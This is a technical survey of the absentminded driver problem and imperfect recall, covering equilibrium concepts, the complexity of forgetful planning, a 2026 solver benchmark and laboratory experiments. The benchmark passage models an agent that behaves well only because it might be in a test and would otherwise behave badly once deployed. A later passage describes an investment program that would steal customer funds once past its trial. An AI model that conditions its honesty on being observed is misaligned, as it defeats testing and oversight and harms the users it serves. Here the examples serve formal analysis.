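Game theorists often require a strategy to be a best response at every information set, including those a player would reach only by mistake. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet this requirement. Halpern and Pass distinguish two readings of sequential equilibrium. In the first, players commit before the game to strategies that would remain optimal at any information set they reached. In the second, players may reconsider at each information set. The two readings agree under perfect recall but can differ without it.

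On the committed reading, a player who considers a new strategy at an information set may change her behaviour only there and at sets that lie entirely after it. The bettor who has seen heads can't change her call, because the information set where she makes it also includes a point reached after tails. Halpern and Pass also let players revise several information sets together, much as Hillas and Kvasov do, and they prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

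Halpern and Pass disagree with Hillas and Kvasov about what an agent should do when it finds that it has departed from its plan. In a story that fits Halpern and Pass's example, a walker can turn left at a junction for a payoff of 2, or right towards a hut. At the hut he can stop for 1 or walk on to a second junction that looks just like the first, where left pays 0 and right pays 1.5. He plans to turn left at junctions, but finds himself at the hut. For Halpern and Pass, he treats the right turn as a slip and expects to turn left next time, which would pay 0, so he should stop and take 1. As they understand Hillas and Kvasov, he should conclude that he is someone who turns right at junctions, and walk on to get 1.5.

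For the reading that allows reconsideration, Halpern and Pass build the review into the tree. At each intersection there is a small probability ε that the driver gets to reconsider. This happens at most once, and he remembers it. Let p be his usual probability of continuing and r his probability once he has reconsidered. If he chooses both at the bar, his trip is worth

(1 − ε)p[(1 − ε)(4 − 3p) + ε(4 − 3r)] + ε·r(4 − 3r),

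and the best r is 2/3 − (1 − ε)p/2. As ε shrinks, p approaches 2/3 and r approaches 1/3, the same revision that tempted him on the road. With ε = 0.1, he should use p = 0.72 and r = 0.34, and the trip is worth about 1.37, slightly more than the usual 4/3. The driver who switches to 1/3 is therefore carrying out a plan that he could have made at the bar, provided that such reviews are rare and that he remembers them.

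If the driver can change only his present action and will forget having changed it, the information sets are different, and the same construction gives one of Lambert and colleagues' equilibria. These equilibria extend action-optimality to information sets that the agent doesn't expect to reach. Halpern and Pass stress that they had to assume a lot, including a single review and the same ε everywhere. But both main answers to the driver's problem fit their framework, and the two answers differ in what the driver remembers about his revision.

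### Paying to remember

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, let the agent decide what it forgets, a choice the modeller makes in ordinary trees. Each player chooses a program to play for it, and the program's complexity reduces the player's utility. The program's internal states take the place of information sets, so an agent that chooses a simpler program with fewer states is choosing to forget.

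Their version of the coin bet has two programs. The free one follows the bettor's usual plan and earns 3 on average. The other distinguishes the two results and always calls correctly, but it costs 0.75, which leaves an average of 7/2 − 3/4 = 2.75. She should therefore choose the free one. After heads, however, the free program earns 2 and the other earns 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, so she wants to upgrade. She would also pay for the larger program after tails, where it gains her nothing, but once she has seen heads she no longer cares about that. She may upgrade if she is free to reconsider, but not on the committed reading, which rules out changes that alter her costs on runs that never pass through her present state.

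The two readings coincide if costs are local, meaning that a change at one state never affects the cost of runs that don't reach that state. Running time is an example. If the upgrade costs 0.75 only when the coin lands heads, it gains her 0.25 after heads and an expected 0.125 before the toss, so she would include it in her plan from the start. In an ordinary tree she could not have done this, because she would have had to make the same choice in both cases. Here a new program can add new states, and so new information sets.

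This doesn't resolve the driver's problem. Halpern and Pass again use the probability of reaching a point, not the probability of being there now. They also consider a person who checks the program at a random step and decides whether to replace it. They report that, with beliefs suited to that case, one can construct a version of the driver's problem that has local costs but no equilibrium when the agent is free to reconsider.

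### Forgetting in order to be believed

An agent may also want to forget because of how others will respond. In 2025 Schlegel and Sun modelled this with an imaginary pill that erases chosen observations. The agent can take the pill only once and remembers taking it, and the other players see the agent take it.

In an example they credit to Wei Dai, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, at an amount that the seller thinks is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers who value the product at less than 0.6 refuse to buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price on the second. The seller earns

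0.4·(0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3·0.3 = 0.45.

A seller who will forget the customer charges 0.5 each day. The customer has no reason to refuse a price they would otherwise accept, and the seller earns ½·(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

A seller who could commit to charging 0.5 on both days would earn just as much without forgetting anything. Forgetting helps because it removes the temptation to raise the price and the customer knows this. In a problem with no other players, an agent could not do better by taking the pill, since it can always act as if it had forgotten.

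Forgetting is hard to make credible, because people can't prove they have forgotten and a computer may hold a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running AI agents on secure hardware that lets outsiders check which code is running. A buyer's agent could then inspect a secret before purchase and verifiably delete it if the buyer declined.

### Following the plan one would have made

Wei Dai advises the driver not to calculate anything new on the road. This advice follows updateless decision theory, an approach that he and others defend. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected payoff, as judged before it has observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for its present situation. One way to formalise this is to describe the world as a program that runs the driver's decision procedure at each intersection with a fresh random input. The procedure chooses the rule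 with the highest average payoff, which is to exit on a third of the inputs.

This gives the bettor a reason to stay out after heads that doesn't depend on commitment to an earlier decision. When she has to make the call, she will work out the same policy again, so if she entered, she would call tails.

One can reply that this settles what to plan, but not how to reason when no plan was made. A driver who starts thinking about his trip only when he sees an exit never weighed strategies at the bar. He needs a reason to judge his options from the bar instead of from the exit. A defender can answer that the decision tree has a starting point whether or not anyone planned there. This answer is persuasive for the driver's original problem, where everyone agrees on the tree.

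It is less helpful when something happens that is not in the tree, such as a stranger's offer at an intersection to buy the trip. To work out a price, an updateless driver must first decide how likely it was, from his viewpoint at the bar, that the offer would come at each intersection. If such offers are very rare, his price is 8/5, the same as he would get from frequency beliefs.

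## What replaces backward recursion when a strategy has to be computed?

The driver's best plan takes a few lines of algebra to find, because his ex ante value has one variable and one peak. Larger problems have many information sets, and without perfect recall the agent can't solve them one at a time, working back from the end. It has to maximise the ex ante value over all its action probabilities together.

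### Trees and polynomials

A strategy's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs at the end points of the decision tree, each multiplied by the probabilities of all the chance moves and actions on the path to that end point. This sum is a polynomial in the action probabilities. Repeated visits to an information set raise the polynomial's degree, as with the p² in the driver's 4p − 3p².

A polynomial can also be translated into a game with imperfect recall. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) uses a one-to-one correspondence between such games and polynomials in several variables. In the single-agent construction by Tewolde and colleagues, a chance move first picks one of the polynomial's terms, all equally likely. The agent then makes one decision for each variable in that term, counting repeats, and all decisions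 about the same variable share an information set. If at every decision the agent picks the action that the variable stands for, it receives the term's coefficient times the number of terms; otherwise it receives nothing.

Take 4p − 3p² again. It has two terms, so the tree starts with a fair coin. After heads, the agent decides once, and continuing pays 8. After tails, it has to decide again if it continues, and continuing twice pays −6. Exiting always pays 0, and the agent cannot tell the three decision points apart. Its ex ante value is

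½·8p + ½·(−6)p² = 4p − 3p².

This tree leaves out the home and the motel, but its best strategy is still p = 2/3. A constant term is even simpler to convert, since it becomes a branch that ends the problem immediately. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives the example 2 + 3x₁₁x₂₁ − 5x₁₂x₂₂ + 4x₂₁². This polynomial has four terms, so the branch for the 2 has a payoff of 4 × 2 = 8.

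Planning for a forgetful agent is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials over probabilities.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

With perfect recall, an agent can find an optimal strategy in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any strategy reaches a given target value is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a proof of "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

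One of the proofs by Tewolde and colleagues starts from a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can hold at once. In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks a condition and the agent assigns true or false to the condition's three variables, one after another. The agent forgets its earlier answers and never learns which condition chance picked. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition and 0 otherwise. Since it must treat a variable the same way wherever it comes up, it can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. This agent is not absentminded. With absentmindedness, the problem is NP-hard even with a single information set.

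Gimbert and colleagues classified the exact question more precisely, as complete for the existential theory of the reals. This is the class of questions about whether real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. It contains NP and is probably larger. "Complete" means that the question belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. For the driver, the question is whether some p between 0 and 1 satisfies 4p − 3p² ≥ t.

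The question is hard to place in NP partly because the best probabilities may be irrational, so nobody can write them out in full as a proof. Suppose a road has three indistinguishable exits that pay 0, 1 and 1, and driving past them all pays 0. If the driver continues past each exit with probability p, the ex ante value is p − p³, which peaks at p = 1/√3. The question becomes NP-complete if a small shortfall from the target is acceptable. It remains NP-hard even if the permitted error is a fixed fraction of the payoff range below 1/8.

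Removing chance moves doesn't make the problem easier; *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that absentmindedness can replace them. For example, two consecutive moves at one information set can replace a fair coin flip. The agent chooses left with probability x each time. "Left then right" leads to one part of the tree, "right then left" leads to the other, and any other sequence gives a payoff of zero. The first two sequences each have probability x(1 − x), so they are equally likely whatever x is.

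### Climbing to the nearest peak

Since optimal strategies are hard to find, researchers often settle for action-optimal ones, which they call equilibria of causal decision theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these are exactly the strategies that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints. At each information set, the ex ante value must have the same slope in the direction of every action the agent uses, and no larger slope in the direction of any unused action. An action's slope is its expected payoff at a visit, under frequency beliefs, times the expected number of visits, so the test is the one-action check in another form.

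Backward recursion can still identify small changes that would improve a strategy, though it no longer finds the strategy in a single pass. For a fixed strategy, one pass down the tree gives the probability of reaching each point, and one pass back up gives the continuation payoffs. Together they give the slope of expected value with respect to each action's probability, in time proportional to the size of the tree. A gradient method then shifts some probability to the actions with larger slopes and repeats both passes.

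The next table shows how hard each task is for a single agent, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* summarises the results.

| Task | Exact answer | Extremely small error | Moderate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a target value is reachable | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a strategy that passes the evidential test | No result | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
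| Find a strategy that passes the causal test | No result | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

CLS covers problems solvable by moving uphill through a continuous region to a point where no small move helps. Such a point always exists, but reaching it may take a very long time. PLS is a similar class for searches that move in separate steps, and it is probably harder. The evidential results in the table assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without that limit, no polynomial-time method can find an evidential strategy even to moderate precision, unless a widely held assumption about complexity is false.

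*Imperfect-Recall Games* asks whether these differences make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The differences are a practical reason to use the causal test, but the test is easier to satisfy partly because it is a weaker condition. On the three-exit road where always exiting is the best plan and is worth 7, the ex ante value falls to a low point at p = 7/30 and then rises to a second, lower peak of 6.5 at p = 1/2. A gradient method that takes small steps reaches the best plan only if it starts below 7/30, so from a random starting point it misses the best plan about three times in four.

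The driver there loses only half a point, but the loss can be much larger. In their 2026 benchmark paper, Tewolde and colleagues construct the polynomial (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, where x is a probability. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, its value is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. The value increases towards x = 0 from any x below about 0.89, so following the slope uphill from a random start leads to x = 0 about nine times in ten.

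### Sixty-one test problems

Computer scientists have practical reasons to solve such problems. A designer can specify exactly what a program forgets, whereas human forgetting is unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error and must judge the driver's ability, but isn't allowed to store information about the driver. They also describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones, each acting for a day without contact with the others. The system would learn little if every phone made the same choice, so it should randomise its choices. Copies of one program, some perhaps running in simulations, may also lack information that another copy has.

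The benchmark paper of February 2026 turns some of these cases into test problems. In the first family, a tester simulates an agent before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell simulation from deployment. In a small example, the agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed, 1 for behaving well, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Suppose the tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent, repeats this after a first pass, and always deploys after a second. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its ex ante value is

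(10 − 9g)(5 + 4g + 16g²)/25.

Always behaving badly is worth 2 and always behaving well is worth 1. The agent does best by behaving well with probability g of about 0.55, which is worth 2.43. The possibility of a test therefore makes it behave well more than half the time, although it would prefer to behave badly.

In the second family, which is about privacy, an agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable people, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone who turns out to be unsuitable. This resembles a game of Battleship in which the player remembers hits but not misses. The third family consists of random trees with payoffs between 0 and 1. The 61 problems range in size from 86 points to about 23 million.

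Tewolde and colleagues compared eight methods. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the global optimum and can certify it. The other seven search for points that satisfy the first-order conditions. Three are gradient methods: ordinary gradient ascent, optimistic gradient ascent, and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes. The other four are versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total, for each action, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use, and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. RM+ resets negative totals to zero, and the predictive versions also use a prediction of the next gradient.

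Each run stopped when the first-order conditions held to within a millionth, after 6,000 steps, or after four hours (twelve hours for the three largest detection problems). The figures for the seven local methods are medians over 12 random starts.

| Method | Problems on which it matched the best value found | Problems on which it converged |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
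| Optimistic gradient ascent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Predictive RM+ | 70.5% | 80.3% |

Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. The next table gives the value and time for some of these problems.

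| Problem and number of points | Gurobi | Gradient ascent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 34,000 | 10.44, 1 h 42 min | 10.44, 5 s | 10.44, 10 s | 10.44, 3 s |
| Simulation, 540,000 | 6.41, unfinished | 8.54, 48 s | 8.54, 2 min 39 s | 8.54, 19 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | no strategy | 14.01, 45 min | 14.01, 21 min | 14.01, 7 min |
| Detection, 1,000 | 13.00, 1 min 24 s | 13.00, 0.13 s | 13.00, 0.13 s | 13.00, 0.36 s |
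| Detection, 2.2 million | no strategy | 16.20, unfinished | 15.87, 23 min | 16.36, 3 h 13 min |
| Detection, 18 million | no strategy | 26.38, unfinished | 26.48, unfinished | 26.71, unfinished |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65, 39 s | 0.65, 5 min 56 s |
| Random, 23 million | no strategy | 0.94, 3 h 37 min | 0.97, 13 min | 0.96, 23 min |

The paper's main conclusion is that regret matching consistently beats the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude in speed. The results support this better for ordinary gradient ascent than for AMSGrad, which converged on all but one problem and was often faster than RM+. However, AMSGrad used the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune. RM+ also found better strategies on the large detection problems.

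Local methods did surprisingly well given how badly they can fail in theory. Wherever Gurobi finished on a simulation or detection problem, RM+ reached the same value. Local methods did less well on the random problems. On one with 12,200 points, Gurobi found the optimum of 1.00 after nearly two hours, while gradient ascent stopped at 0.97 after three seconds. For the largest problems, nobody knows how far the best strategy found is from the optimum.

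Neither gradient ascent nor regret matching is always safer. If the ex ante value is 16x²(1 − x)², the best x is 1/2, but regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the value and the slope are both 0, and it stays there. Gradient ascent finds 1/2 if it starts close enough. On another polynomial, gradient ascent gets stuck on a low peak in the middle while regret matching jumps to the optimum at one end. When the benchmark researchers ran their tests, no one had proved that regret matching converges on such problems. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) shows that a form of RM+ does converge to an approximate first-order point, whereas plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

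Recursion can also be restored if an agent always knows how many moves have been made. Carminati and colleagues convert a game between two forgetful sides into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which standard methods can solve. The new game may be exponentially larger, depending on how much a player can forget.

### How much is memory worth?

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by the best expected payoff without it. The paper restores recall by splitting information sets only as far as necessary for the agent to remember its earlier information sets and actions, so the agent regains only information it once had. With perfect recall, the driver always gets home and earns 4 instead of averaging 4/3, so his value of recall is 3. The ratio depends on where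 the payoff scale starts, so adding 1 to each of his payoffs would lower it to 15/7.

Memory can raise a single agent's best payoff only if the problem has absentmindedness or chance moves. The example of the person with the key has neither, so that person can earn 2 whether or not they remember where the key is.

Berker and colleagues bound the effect of absentmindedness by calculating an agent's best chance of reaching a particular end point. Getting home takes one "continue" and one "exit" from the same information set, so the driver's best chance is ½·½ = ¼. Memory can therefore multiply his payoff by at most 4. The actual figure is 3 because he still gets a positive payoff at the motel, and it would be 4 if that payoff were zero. The bound grows quickly with the number of visits. If an agent has to choose left five times and then right five times at one information set, and any mistake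 ends the problem with a payoff of zero, its best chance of success is 1 in 1,024.

Chance moves can have a similar effect. Suppose chance picks one of n symbols, which the agent sees and has to enter twice. If the agent forgets the symbol after the first entry, it succeeds one time in n, whereas with memory it always succeeds. If a problem has both features, the value of recall is at most the product of the two bounds. Calculating the exact value is NP-hard, and so is choosing which memories to restore when the agent can have only some of them.

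Memory can also do harm when there is another player. In one example, an investment program handles a customer's money after a free trial. If the program cannot tell the trial from handling real money, it behaves honestly in both, because if it cheated it would probably be caught in the trial. With perfect recall, it would wait until after the trial and steal the money, so the customer refuses to deal with it and both are worse off. When there is no other player, memory never lowers the agent's best payoff, but it can make the agent's worst equilibrium worse, because it splits one decision into several that the agent reviews separately.

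### The most that information could be worth

In October 2026, Berker and colleagues extended the question to any additional information and removed the dependence on particular payoffs. They define the information's value as the largest factor by which it could raise the best expected payoff, over all possible non-negative payoffs. A designer who doesn't yet know what a system will be used for could then bound how much a privacy rule would reduce its best expected payoff. The results exclude absentmindedness, so they don't cover the absentminded driver problem.

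This factor can be found by colouring the end points that a plan using the extra information can reach. Two end points must have different colours if they require different actions at the same original information set, because no single pure strategy without the information can reach both. One less informed strategy can therefore cover all the end points of a given colour. The smallest number of colours needed, if an end point may take fractions of several colours, is the plan's fractional chromatic number. The largest such number over all plans is the value of the information.

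If the bettor who forgets the coin could remember it, she could call correctly after both heads and tails. These two outcomes require different calls, so they need two colours, and memory can at most double her expected payoff. It doubles her payoff if a correct call pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Similarly, if good and bad used cars are equally likely, an inspection can at most double the expected payoff of a buyer who cannot tell them apart.

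The value of recall need not be a whole number, although the value of learning everything else always is if the agent already has perfect recall. Suppose chance picks one of five cases arranged in a circle, and the agent sees which one but then forgets it. Each pair of neighbouring cases shares a decision at which the two require opposite actions. A forgetful agent's plan can succeed in at most two cases, while a plan with memory succeeds in all five, so the value of recall is 5/2.

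Deciding whether the value of perfect information reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The same question about the value of recall is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still. Even given the best plan with memory, it can be hard to verify how far every forgetful plan falls short of it.

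## Do people change their plans when they are made to forget?

To test the driver's problem on people, an experimenter has to either make them forget a recent decision or find a substitute for forgetting. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make people absentminded, so they used a substitute.

### Two people in place of one driver

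Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem. Two subjects with the same payoffs formed a team, and each was randomly assigned an exit without knowing which one.

Subjects who were repeatedly given new random partners behaved close to the symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents continue with the planning-optimal probability. *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) reports that pairs who stayed together throughout settled into an arrangement in which one person exited and the other continued. With the driver's payoffs, that arrangement earns more than a single forgetful driver can.

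Piccione and Rubinstein objected that the driver can't give his two selves different instructions. Fixed partners can learn different roles from earlier rounds, so the treatment with changing partners is closer to the driver's situation. But it still involves two people who can't communicate, and neither of them made a plan for the whole trip that they could later abandon. Deck and Sarangi add that people in a team may exit less often because they care about their partner's money or like to leave the partner something to decide.

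### Making one person forget

Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real forgetting by dividing people's attention. They recruited 54 students, who used handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. Each student saw 30 screens, for five seconds each. Every screen showed a road map with three payoffs, on which the student had to choose "exit" or "stay", and a letter to match for 10 cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, with other maps in between. The student's first choice on a map applied to the first exit, and the second choice applied to the second exit. A map came back even if the student had already exited, so seeing it again didn't show the student which choice they had made before.

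On one map, students earned $1 for leaving at the first exit, $5 for leaving at the second and $2 for reaching the end of the road. These are the driver's payoffs plus 1, so the planning-optimal probability of continuing is still 2/3. Of the 51 students who answered both times, 51% chose to exit both times, 22% chose to stay both times, 14% chose to stay only the first time and 14% only the second, so they stayed only about 35% of the time. They earned about $1.80 on average, although always staying would have guaranteed $2 and the best strategy averages $2.33.

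The 35% rate of staying is close to 1/3, the probability that tempts a driver who reviews the rest of his trip, but it probably averages some students who favoured exiting with others who favoured staying. If every student had stayed with probability 0.35, independently each time, about 55% would have made the same choice twice, but 73% did.

Haste or error also explains some of the exits. On a map that paid $2, $5 and $4, a driver should always stay, whichever formula he uses, yet 64% of the students took the first exit. On a map that paid a dollar less at every point, only 36% did. Any rule based on expected payoff gives the same answer for both maps, and Deck and Sarangi call the result perplexing. Risk aversion doesn't explain the exits on the driver's map either, because staying is the safe choice there.

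The evidence that the students forgot is reasonably good. In a memory test afterwards, they were asked which of 16 maps they had seen. Excluding the maps from the first and last periods, their average score was 7.5 out of 14, compared with 7 for guessing, and they said they had seen more than half of the new maps. But the driver's problem depends on whether students knew at the second showing that they had already seen the map, and the test came later. The two showings of the driver's map were only 40 or 45 seconds apart, so some students may have remembered it then and forgotten it by the test. Deck and Sarangi reply that the students had seen each map twice by the time of the test, which should have helped them remember.

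The experiment's weakest part is its measure of planning. After the memory test, students programmed an imaginary car either to exit every time or to stay every time. On the driver's map, 54% programmed the car to stay although they had taken the first exit earlier, and Deck and Sarangi count them as showing the paradox. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, object that the students could randomise between exits but the car could not. The best program is to stay, but the best strategy on the road is to take the first exit one time in three. A student who followed both would therefore seem inconsistent a third of the time.

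### Planning with an urn

Levati and colleagues let people randomise in both stages. Their 144 students in Jena filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew from it. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for each map, and the computer used it at both intersections. In the driving stage, each map appeared twice among many others, and they filled a new urn each time. This stage had 144 decisions and no time limit. The students learned their results only at the end of the session, so they could not infer their position from earlier payoffs.

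Ten sets of payoffs had the driver's dilemma, and each was shown on four background colours. One set was the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, in a currency worth 0.7 euro cents a unit.

For half of the students, the first urn filled for a map applied to the first intersection, as on a real road. These students could use elapsed time as a clue, because a map shown late in the session was more likely to be on its second showing. For the other half, chance determined which urn applied to which intersection, so elapsed time was no help. This random-order version resembles Gilboa's model, with one forgetful person in both roles. Forgetting still matters here, because a student who recognised a map could choose "continue" once and "exit" once, which is worth 2 in the driver's original units.

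Half of the students in each version also had to guess, at every map, whether they were at the first or second intersection, and bet on their answer. The table gives the average probability of continuing on two of the maps.

| Version | Driver's payoffs (best plan 0.67): planned | On the road | Payoffs 20, 50, 30 (best plan 0.75): planned | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real order, with guesses | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
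| Real order, no guesses | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Random order, with guesses | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Random order, no guesses | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Once on the road, the students continued less often than they had planned, in all four groups and on all ten dilemma maps. On average, their probability of continuing fell to 69% of the planned level in the real-order version and to 85% in the random-order version. Levati and colleagues conclude that absentminded people's decisions can be inconsistent over time if they can't commit themselves to a plan.

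The real-order results are clear, but they also reflect whatever the students inferred from elapsed time. In the random-order version, the effect is about half as large and less certain. Levati and colleagues call all but three of the 40 comparisons significant, which is true at the 10% level. At the usual 5% level, five are not significant, all in the random-order version.

The students seemed to forget. When they bet on their position, they chose the safest bet 85% of the time in the real-order version and 81% in the random-order version, where nobody could know the position. Levati and colleagues estimate that students recalled an earlier showing only about 2–3% of the time.

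### What else could explain the change?

A student who is always cautious, or always makes the same arithmetical mistake, should make the same error in both stages. Comparing each student's plans with that student's later choices removes such errors, which is an advantage over Deck and Sarangi's design. It doesn't remove errors that arise only on the road, where the problem is harder.

It also doesn't remove changes over time, because everyone planned first and drove afterwards. In the random-order group that made no guesses, the probability of continuing fell by about 9 percentage points per hundred decisions, although later decisions were no more likely to apply to the second intersection. The average gap between plan and choice in this group was also about 9 points, so tiredness or boredom in a two-hour session could account for much of the gap. This explanation is less plausible for the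 random-order group that did make guesses, where the probability changed by less than 3 points per hundred decisions and the gap was about 6 points.

The result for the driver's own payoffs also gives little evidence about which formula people use. The students planned to continue more often than the optimal two times in three. A driver who expects to continue with probability 0.78 at the other intersection, and who reviews only his present action, should exit for certain. Both formulas therefore predict that he will continue less often than he planned. In the random-order group that made guesses, the average probability of continuing fell from 0.74 to 0.69, which brought it closer to the best plan.

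The map with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30 is a better test, because there the students planned to continue less often than was optimal. If they reviewed only their present action, they should now continue for certain. If they reviewed the rest of the trip, they should lower their probability of continuing from about 0.63 to about 0.75 − 0.63/2 = 0.44. They lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.58. These figures are averages over different people, but the change is in the direction that the formula for the rest of the trip predicts.

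Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were, instead of weighing both possibilities. This simpler habit would have the same effect. With the driver's payoffs in the real-order version, students who guessed that they were at the first intersection continued with probability 0.84, and those who guessed the second continued with probability 0.32. In the random-order version, the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.59, even though guesses there were no better than chance.

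A map that paid 50, 10 and 30 supports this suggestion. The best plan is to exit at once for 50, and neither formula gives a reason to change it. But someone who imagines being at the second intersection would rather continue for 30 than exit for 10. The students planned to continue with probability 0.02 on this map, but on the road they continued with probability 0.23. A hunch about one's position can explain both the increase here and the decrease on the dilemma maps, whereas reviewing the rest of the trip explains only the decrease.

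### An investor who decides only once

These experiments have had little follow-up. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists only the study by Levati and colleagues as citing *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*, the 2009 journal version of Deck and Sarangi's paper. No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared since 2014.

A later experiment used the driver's story with a different decision problem. In *Temptation and Retirement Accounts*, Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues (2020) asked 27 people, mostly students, whether they should put their retirement savings in a safe asset that paid 1 or a risky one that paid 4 or 0 with equal probability. The subjects then tried to count exit signs that flashed past too quickly. A coin toss determined whether there were 16 signs, in which case the risky asset paid nothing, or 17, in which case it paid 4. The subjects then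 made their actual choice. Sixteen people chose the safe asset both times, eight switched from safe to risky, and three did something else.

Salaghe and colleagues interpret the eight switches as examples of the driver's time inconsistency. But each person invested only once, so nobody could forget an earlier visit. The risky asset was also worth 2 on average from the start, so planning to choose the safe one did not maximize expected payoff. In pilot studies, many people had picked the risky asset when asked what they planned to do, and Salaghe and colleagues changed the question to what people should do. A person who recommended the safe asset and then chose the risky one had not necessarily changed plans.

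The instructions may also have encouraged switching. Subjects had to calculate the value of the risky asset as 4 times their probability of having counted correctly. By that formula, someone certain of having counted 16 signs would value the asset at 4, although it would pay nothing. Six of the eight who switched said they were very confident in their count.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the dispute

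Under the rules of the experiment by Levati and colleagues, each urn in the driving stage applied to only one intersection. A student who reasoned as if the present urn would also apply at the next intersection had misunderstood what the choice controlled. The same reasoning would fit the rules of an experiment in which the latest urn stayed in place for the rest of the trip, like the replacement program that Piccione and Rubinstein imagined.

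An experiment can therefore show how people respond to a particular set of rules, but the disagreement is about which rules describe the original driver. Agreement among subjects wouldn't settle it either, because if they all continued with probability 4/9 at both intersections, they would earn less per trip on average than by continuing with probability 2/3.
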